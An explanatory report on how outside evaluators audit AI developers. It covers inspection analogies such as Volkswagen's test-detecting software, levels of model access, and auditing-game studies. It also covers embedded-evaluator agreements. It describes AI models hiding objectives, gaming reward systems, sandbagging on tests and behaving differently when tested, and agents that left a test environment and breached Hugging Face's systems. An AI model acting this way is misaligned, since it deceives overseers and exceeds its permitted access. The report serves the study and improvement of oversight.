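Hiding an inspection's date stops people from preparing, but they can still behave differently once the inspector arrives. The Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals, inspects them without notice. In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared patients admitted during an inspection week with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before or after. They used 2008 to 2012 records for 1,984 hospitals from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65.

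Patients admitted during an inspection had a 30-day death rate of 7.03%, compared with 7.21% for those admitted in the surrounding weeks. Adjusting for differences between the patients narrowed the gap to 0.12 percentage points, or roughly one fewer death per 830 admissions during inspections. At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 points. The margin of error for the overall figure only just excludes zero, but the sample is large, with about 245,000 admissions in inspection weeks.

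Staff apparently did something better during the inspection, though the records don't show what. They did not keep it up afterwards. Inspectors can therefore see better work than usual even when they arrive unannounced.

The study can't show whether surprise visits raise standards in general, because it had no comparison group of hospitals exempt from them.

### A car that recognised its test

US regulators tested diesel cars in a laboratory, using a fixed pattern of speeds that every manufacturer knew. Software in Volkswagen's cars recognised the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and turned the pollution controls fully on. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation.

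Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on public roads. The two Volkswagens exceeded the limit many times over, while the third, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. The researchers did not need Volkswagen's permission. But they could not tell from their measurements why the Volkswagens exceeded the limit, and the company blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted to the software only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its next year's models for sale.

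The road test worked because its conditions differed from those the software was programmed to recognize. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to tell a test from ordinary use without anyone at the company intending it. In that case, questioning staff about cheating might turn up nothing.

### Inspectors who stay

A resident inspector sees how a site runs in ordinary weeks as well as during inspections. Banks have had resident examiners for decades, and Anthropic compares METR's team to them.

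There is fair evidence that close supervision makes banks safer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the biggest banks in each Federal Reserve district with similar banks that rank lower in a different district and so receive less of their supervisors' time. The banks that got more attention held safer loans and had steadier results, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

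Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied the opposite change in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*. In 1983 a regulator of savings institutions moved an office from Little Rock to Dallas and lost many of its examiners. The institutions it oversaw then took more risks than comparable ones elsewhere. However, both studies measure the amount of supervision, and neither isolates the effect of stationing examiners on site.

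An examiner with a desk at the bank may also come to share the bank's point of view, which is another form of regulatory capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its work. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred to banks and were reluctant to speak up.

Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed stationed at Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded her meetings, and ProPublica reported on the recordings in 2014. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy and then dismissed her. The New York Fed denied that the dismissal had anything to do with the finding, and her lawsuit failed.

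These accounts come from one institution and can't show how common capture is. They are also compatible with the statistical evidence, since supervision could reduce risk on average and still be too lenient. An embedded evaluator at an AI company works as close to the staff as an examiner does, but has no legal right to stay.

### What carries over to AI developers

The Gujarat results on choosing and paying auditors probably carry over best, because the conflict of interest comes from the auditor's income and has little to do with pollution. AI developers also mostly choose their own evaluators. But the researchers in Gujarat had 18 audit firms in the first year and 27 in the second to assign among 233 plants. There are only a handful of leading AI developers and few evaluators qualified to examine them, so random assignment would keep producing the same pairs, and evaluators would still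 have reason to stay on good terms with companies they expected to evaluate again. With so few developers, there would also be no sizeable comparison group, so an effect like the one in Gujarat could occur but be impossible to detect statistically.

Re-measurement is harder to copy for AI. An engineer could return to the same outlet, measure the same pollutant and compare the result with a legal limit. AI has no settled standard of that kind, and two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough. If their pay depended on matching a second evaluator, they might learn to give the conventional answer. Re-measurement is better suited to narrow factual claims, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised to run.

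Satellites and road tests exposed gaming because the inspected firms did not control the measurements. A researcher with an ordinary account can similarly check whether a public AI model behaves as the developer's published results suggest. She has no such check for a model that the company uses only internally, or for its incident records. Even with those records, she may need an employee to explain whether an alert was serious or routine, which makes her dependent on the people she is examining, much as a bank examiner is.

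AI systems also change quickly, which weakens the comparison. When the engineers in Gujarat returned after about ten days, the factory was still the same. An AI developer may have altered its model or safeguards in that time, so a different second result could mean either that the first evaluator was wrong or that the system has changed. Rapid change also makes past inspections a poorer guide to where to look next. Gujarat's regulator had some idea of which plants were dirtiest, and it lost much of the benefit of that knowledge when its extra visits were assigned at random. An evaluator who knows mainly about last year's models would lose less by choosing at random.

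## How much can an evaluator find at each level of access?

An evaluator with black-box access sends an AI model inputs and studies its outputs. When Google lobbied the European Union over its AI law in 2021, it claimed that methods such as input/output testing would always verify an AI system's performance better than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues, who argued for deeper access in 2024, call that claim unsubstantiated.

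An evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts a language model might receive, so she has to guess which ones matter. If the model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase (a flaw known as a backdoor), she may never type that phrase. If the developer has put a filter in front of the model, she can't tell whether a refusal came from the filter or the model. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because the reasons language models give for their decisions often differ from what produced those decisions. Even when she finds a failure, she learns little about its cause, which makes the failure hard to fix properly.

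Casper and colleagues accept that black-box attacks can work very well. In 2024, people writing prompts by hand were among the best at breaking language models. Software found several of the strongest attacks on closed models by searching the internals of an open one. Black-box testing is therefore good at finding problems but much worse at ruling them out.

### What each kind of access lets an evaluator check

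Sampling through an API is enough to check a claim about how often something happens, such as "the model refuses at least 99% of requests for a poison recipe". If an evaluator draws 300 such requests at random and the model refuses them all, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would refuse all 300 only about 5% of the time. In general, n trials without a failure put the failure rate below roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. This limit applies only to the pool of requests she drew from, and an attacker may use a wording outside it.

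Token probabilities (a token is a word or part of one) let an evaluator check claims about very rare answers. Suppose a company claims that its model gives one specific dangerous answer less than once in a million tries. Supporting that claim by sampling would take about three million tries. With token probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the figure directly by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's successive tokens, though the result applies only to that exact wording.

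Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An evaluator who can read it can check whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability. The model might instead have disguised a refusal, or worked out the right answer and then given another, and an evaluator can't rule these out from the wrong answer alone. The written reasoning may leave out what led to the answer, so finding nothing suspicious in it is only weak evidence that the model lacked the ability.

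Some developers can give evaluators a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, or can switch off the filters around the model. Evaluators can then check whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge or merely declines to share it, which matters because someone may later find a way around the refusals. They can also test the filters and the model separately to find out how much protection each provides.

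Fine-tuning is the way to check a developer's claim to have removed a dangerous ability, since ordinary training may only have suppressed it. If fine-tuning on a few examples brings the ability back, the model probably had it all along, although the evaluator has to rule out that the examples taught it. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

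An evaluator with access to a model's weights and activations can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to an input would alter the chance of a given output. Software can use these gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, so she doesn't have to guess which ones to try. She can also alter the activations directly, which can bring out failures that no known prompt triggers.

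Casper and colleagues say this access helps to test, for example, the claim that a model doesn't pander to its users' politics. An evaluator who sees only outputs can only collect conversations in which the model did or didn't pander. If she also has the model's activations, she can train a classifier to tell from them whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't, the model probably isn't carrying the information it would need to pander. This is strong evidence but not a guarantee, because a better classifier might still find that information.

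Evaluators need the training data to check a claim such as "we removed research on making viruses more transmissible". A model could fail a virology test even if that research was in its training data, because it might have learned little from it. Searching training data can also reveal unexpected content. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked.

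Documents and interviews are the main way to check what the company did. Dated records can confirm that a safety team saw the final test results before a launch, or that a published score was typical of the company's internal runs rather than the best of twenty. Interviews can cover what nobody wrote down, such as why a team abandoned a test, but they depend on memory and candour. An evaluator without either has to take the company's word. METR once received a written assurance from OpenAI that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

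### Three access levels and the EU Code

That assurance is one of the examples in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Jacob Charnock and colleagues classify access by three aspects: access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it. The information covers training data, the set-up in which the model will run, and the developer's own tests and safeguards.

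Charnock and colleagues treat the aspects of access separately because a developer can grant a lot of one and little of another, and the first often doesn't make up for the second. A backdoor may be easy to detect from a model's internals but very hard to detect by querying it, even for an evaluator who has the entire training dataset. An evaluator with four days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal test reports. In some cases, one kind of access can partly make up for a lack of another. Token probabilities, for instance, give a precise result from fewer samples, which helps when time is short.

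They then combine the aspects into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model access** | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, written reasoning, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, control over sampling, filter scores | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct access to the filters |
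| **Information** | Standing instructions to the model, its tools, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work and perform | Detailed settings for tools and sampling, methods behind the internal tests | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports, data used for safety training, rules on employee access |
| **Time** | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
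| **Possible use** | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |
| **Matching term in the EU Code** | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row refers to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. Under the Code, "appropriate" may mean any of the three terms in the table, but the Code doesn't list the access that each requires. Charnock and colleagues matched the terms to levels of access using their own interpretation, and they warn that meeting "best practice" or "the state of the art" would not necessarily satisfy the Code.

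AL1 offers more access than the label "black-box" suggests, since a researcher with a customer account normally gets neither a helpful-only model nor the option to turn off the filters. The boundary between grey-box and white-box access is also debatable. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. A company's promise of "grey-box access" therefore means little unless the company lists what the evaluator may do.

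### Experiments with planted flaws

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The evidence on what these methods find therefore comes mostly from experiments on models with planted flaws. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a well-known game in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its behaviour, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams discovered the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, report. Access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team limited to an API failed, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute.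 But How Much?*

This fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but only one team was limited to an API, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled. The successful approach also combined weights with training data, so the result alone can't show which of them mattered. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between human teams. Later experiments with other planted flaws are less favorable to white-box tools.

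In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two that were sandbagging and three harmless ones with odd habits. A second team had 160 working hours to tell them apart, using the models' answers and activations. It correctly identified one sandbagging model, missed the other, and misclassified all three harmless models as sandbagging.

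The same team then received another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, and got two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer restored both sandbagging models to full performance. But training sometimes improved harmless models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Fine-tuning was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it for removal. Removing sandbagging may be enough for an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be.

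The activations were harder to use. They correctly indicated deception in one model, but the odd habits of the harmless models also caused false alarms. The first team built its models specifically to fool the second, so the game is more like evaluating a dishonest developer than searching for an accidental flaw. One investigating team and five models are also too few to estimate a success rate.

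*AuditBench* has many more trials. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts through ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best tool, which needed no access to the model's internals. This tool used another AI system to write many varied passages, which the model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

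White-box tools helped the agent audit some models but not others. On the models easiest to audit, they raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against disclosure, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's activations into recognisable concepts. With it, the agent identified a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 through conversation alone, but it succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools. On a model that cheated on coding tests, the autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions.

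Part of the problem was therefore the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. A human expert or a more capable agent might have learned more from the same clues. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar ranking with other models and tools. White-box tools consistently helped an AI auditor guess what a model was concealing, but the best results came from writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting it continue. Standard API access doesn't always allow this, but allowing it would expose much less of a company's technology than sharing the weights, so evaluators should probably ask for it first.

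Black-box methods may do well in these studies partly because the models' text reveals so much. To isolate this effect, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models explained their real rule, some explained a false one, and some were not trained to explain their decisions. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based methods improved the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Most other white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit.

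Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what internal access can add. If an auditor already makes the best possible use of the decisions and explanations, the gain in accuracy from a white-box tool is at most

√(I / 2)

where I is the amount of information the tool provides about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor already has. If a truthful explanation has already revealed the whole rule, I is zero and the tool can't help. Internal access is most valuable when a model's own account is unreliable, but an evaluator may not know beforehand whether it is.

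How researchers plant a flaw can also affect which tools seem to work. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method. The original training had reduced the models' scores for general conversation to 85.7% of the unmodified model's, and had made their written reasoning easy to distinguish from that model's. The more general ability a model regained, the more the logit lens, which translates a model's half-finished computation into words, improved at revealing its hidden rule. Damaged test models may therefore make white-box tools look worse than they would on healthy models. Wang and colleagues also discuss the opposite bias, in which narrow training leaves such an obvious trace in the activations that white-box tools can easily detect it.

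### When more queries can replace deeper access

An evaluator who can't get deeper access might ask for more queries or computing power instead. Goyal and colleagues measured how much these can make up for limited access. They simulated the evaluator with a small neural network, called a probe, trained on examples with known answers. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it had, and the probe's size, which stood in for computing power. They ran each combination 64 times on three tasks.

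| | Measuring unfairness | Detecting substituted answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models audited** | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| **Access, from least to most** | Yes/no prediction, raw score, three internal layers | Yes/no prediction, raw score, three internal layers | Text of the reply, summary of token probabilities, internal states at six depths |
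| **Queries allowed** | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 for each language model |
| **Size of the probe, in parameters** | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

The first task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups, measured as the gap between its average predictions for them. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

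The gap in approval rates between two groups is a property of the model's outputs, so an evaluator can measure it by querying the model. Suppose a lender's model approves about half of each group. The standard error of the measured gap is 10 percentage points with 50 queries per group and one point with 5,000. With the larger sample, the evaluator learns nearly all she needs without seeing inside the model.

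In the second task, the developer cheats by sometimes returning the model's answer for a different applicant than the one the evaluator asked about, and the probe has to detect these substitutions. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random substituted answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

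A probe given only yes/no predictions stayed at about 0.5 regardless of its size or number of queries, because a "yes" is identical for every applicant who receives one. The raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it retains details of the applicant that later layers discard. Extra queries helped only when the probe had access to more than the prediction, and made little difference beyond about 100.

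The third task used real language models instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Access to the internal state nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each deeper state added 0.01 or less. Without any internal states, increasing the number of example replies from 100 to 3,000 raised AUROC by about 0.17, but only to 0.90. A probe with one internal state reached 0.92 with 100 replies and 0.98 with 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 replies.

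The averages hide large differences between models. From text alone, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access raised those scores by 0.21 and 0.08. For Mistral, more replies could make up for the missing internal states. A rule that set the same access for every model would therefore require too much for some or too little for others.

The lie detector also generalised poorly to kinds of lie it had not been trained on. With the most data and access, it scored 0.99 on the kind it had been trained on, but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. It did no better than guessing on Llama and Mistral when a prompt had pressured them into giving a wrong answer. More training examples usually made it slightly worse at recognising unfamiliar lies, and for some kinds so did more access. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the detector had become too specialised. An evaluator looking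 for a kind of deception that nobody has catalogued would face the same difficulty.

More queries can be a fair substitute for internal access when the claim is about average behaviour on a known type of input. They don't help if the outputs lack the relevant information. Lie detection falls between these two cases, and how far extra queries can replace internal access depends on the model.

The figures themselves shouldn't be used to set access rules. The classifiers in the first two tasks take only five inputs, and even the language models came with thousands of replies already labelled as honest or false, which a real evaluator rarely has. Goyal and colleagues' charts also show the best of the 64 runs, chosen using the test data, which overstates the probe's performance. But a better audit method could find more with the same resources, so a poor result doesn't prove that a task is impossible.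 The experiments cover access up to internal states, but not fine-tuning, training data or documents.

### What deeper access costs, and how to reduce it

Developers worry most about leaks. Token probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and someone with activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct part of its weights. An evaluator might also misuse a helpful-only model, or unintentionally carry know-how from one company to a competitor. Even an honest evaluator's notes can be dangerous if they explain how to get round the safeguards.

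The usual technical solution is de facto white-box access, in which the evaluator runs her code on the developer's servers and gets back only the results. Casper and colleagues describe a variant in which she first develops her tests on a mock model and mock data that she can examine freely, then submits them to run on the real model and data.

Deciding which results are safe to return is hard, because a small portion of the weights may reveal very little, while some calculations that look harmless could let a patient thief reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for developers to object to a particular request and have someone else decide.

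If a test needs more freedom than such a system allows, the evaluator can work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Charnock and colleagues suggest adding temporary accounts that expire automatically, access only to the files a task requires, and logs of everything the evaluator opens. Non-disclosure agreements and conflict-of-interest rules cover what the evaluator remembers afterwards. Casper and colleagues point out that AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers, who may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors.

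Privacy is a separate concern because training data and usage records can contain personal information. An evaluator can check whether a dataset includes certain material without getting a copy of it, by submitting a search and receiving a count. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that runs agreed code without exposing the data to either side, could handle more complicated questions. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm that a calculation on hidden data was correct without revealing the data. According to Charnock and colleagues, however, privacy tools need to become more efficient on large computations, and enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

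Technology does less to save staff time. Someone at the company has to set up the accounts, answer questions and supervise sensitive work, often in the busy weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues recommend having one staff member coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't negotiate every evaluation from scratch. Sharing the company's own code can save the evaluator weeks of work on fine-tuning. A longer evaluation may still delay a release, and if the developer keeps changing the model during those 20 days, the evaluator may test a version that nobody will use.

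## What access have AI companies granted to outside evaluators?

METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in 2023. It later asked people not to regard this work as auditing, because it had worked under non-disclosure agreements and without the access a proper evaluation needs. In 2024, no developer had yet formally committed to giving it access. METR published a statement partly to correct people who believed it officially oversaw all the leading companies and would speak up if it found something alarming. It thought companies' reluctance to share access and information held evaluation back more than its own shortage of staff or expertise did. An Anthropic employee gave a different reason in an online discussion, saying that no outside group seemed able to carry out a strong audit yet.

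Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before its public release, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. OpenAI says it has also given outsiders earlier checkpoints since GPT-4. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, asked who had tested the o3 model, OpenAI listed the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and said they had received early checkpoints as well as launch candidates. Outside testers used their own methods to evaluate GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, deception, the planning of laboratory work and hacking.

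Anthropic began sharing more internal evidence in 2025, when METR reviewed the company's first report on the risk that a model might sabotage Anthropic's work. METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For its next such review, in March 2026, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

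METR used that material again in May, when it examined Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the claim but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate, so granting private access did not secure Anthropic an endorsement. But METR still depended on Anthropic to provide the relevant documents.

An Anthropic employee also arranged for one METR researcher to spend three weeks inside the company in early 2026, looking for ways around the systems that monitor its AI agents. This was closer to the embedded evaluation that companies promised later that year, but it covered only some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems.

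### A pilot with four companies

In February 2026 METR started a larger exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether AI agents working inside these companies could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says each company had to let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each company also shared unpublished information about what these models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing.

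The assessment covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided what unpublished company information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a joint public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made small corrections and additions in response to their comments, but the companies had no right to approve the text. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

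METR assessed each company as a whole and did not tie the assessment to a product launch. It could therefore examine models that the companies were already using internally but the public could not use. An evaluator who waits for a launch may miss that period entirely.

Although the companies gave deep access, any of them could withdraw without explanation until it approved the release of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. The public therefore knows which four companies stayed to the end, but not whether any others joined and withdrew. A company that disliked its private report would have had the strongest reason to leave. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that it let companies leave without disclosure partly because its work depends on good relations with them.

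### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI allowed two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit to investigate the incident. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three initially had only two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

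The three had at most 18 working days on site between them. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

More time would have let the researchers read and check more for themselves, but it might not have solved the whole problem. One of them also said that the field lacks good methods for understanding what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

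The way OpenAI extended the access probably reduced its value too. Investigators who expect two days will choose questions they can answer in two days. If they then get four more, they can follow up on their findings, but it is too late to plan the six-day investigation they might have preferred.

### The pledges of September

News of the Hugging Face attack led to public promises of much broader access. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing external evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord,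 which includes a promise of independent assessment.

Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), is that the company should have time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it can also hold back findings that would not help attackers.

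On 29 September Apollo Research argued that evaluators needed the same access as employees, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. It said that a model's danger also depends on the company's safeguards, such as whether monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to a warning, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. It also argued that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

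"Employee-like" access is a vague standard, because employees of the same company don't all have the same access. A salesperson may never see a training run, and few engineers can read the company's legal advice. A company that promises such access therefore has to specify which employees it means, and Anthropic chose its own risk-assessment teams as the benchmark.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it sorts outside evaluators into three tiers. Reuters describes the tiers as still under development. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

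SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is due to test models, attack them to find weaknesses and assess whether they behave as intended. Reuters does not name Faculty's tier, but reports that all of Anthropic's partnerships except the one with METR are at an early stage and have narrower terms. Anthropic is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

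The six METR employees who work in Anthropic's offices are the only evaluators in the third tier. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Reuters quotes METR as promising that its report will describe the scope of its work and the limits on its access.

METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, and Anthropic may remove the same three kinds of information from METR's publications, according to UA.News, which relays a TechCrunch story. Having both restrictions makes sense because people with broad access to internal systems may come across details they were not supposed to see. Excluding architecture could matter for white-box work, because an evaluator who wants to interpret a model's activations needs to know something about how the model's parts fit together.

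The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that all developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and should disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms meet much of this proposal. Reuters does not report how long METR may stay, or how much notice Anthropic would have to give before ending the arrangement.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. California had just sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

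OpenAI's announcement also covers working rules, including those for agreeing on scope, providing a secure on-site environment, handling disputes, talking with employees, and allowing time for responsible disclosure before publication. The rules require disclosure of conflicts of interest and include cooling-off periods, which in other industries usually stop people from immediately taking jobs that would compromise their earlier work. The four agreements differ greatly in what each organisation may see and do.

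#### Apollo Research

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that comes to about 500 working days, compared with 18 at most on site for the Hugging Face investigators. They will look for subversion, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them. The work consists of testing four claims:

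1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

For this, Apollo Research can consult code, training data, records of some training processes and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports. This particularly limits what Apollo can establish about the third claim. If the agreed records cover March to June, for example, finding no attempts at subversion in them is weak evidence that there were none in July. OpenAI can also withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has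 agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

Apollo Research's staff may speak to OpenAI employees whom the company has approved. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches them, they have to involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive. They also can't publish what they learn from a conversation unless they can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an "attestation".

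Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for two weeks. Apollo Research could publish this if the logs it can access show the gap. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo Research could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

Apollo Research plans two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and the other on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI chose an evaluator it already knew. The two organisations had worked together on training methods meant to prevent scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own aims) and on how a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. This experience should help Apollo Research use its four months well.

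#### METR

METR's agreement covers a single training run but gives it more freedom to choose what to investigate. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can sample the run's checkpoints, the model's recorded attempts at tasks, and alerts and other records from OpenAI's monitoring. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, according to the passages from OpenAI's announcement that thezvi quotes.

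In October, METR proposed that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones points out.

A second METR assessment would test whether OpenAI's monitoring can recognise dangerous behaviour. Infobae reports that the assessment's scope was still under discussion when OpenAI made the announcement.

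#### Transluce

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the most detailed account of its own terms of access. From early December, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses in post-training, when developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. They will assess how well these tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.

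Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its team can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read their raw chains of thought. The team can also examine selected alignment tests, many transcripts from past training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce may also run some of its own tests on these models. According to Mother Jones, it can consult only OpenAI researchers the company has approved in advance. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Transluce will publish what it requested, which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

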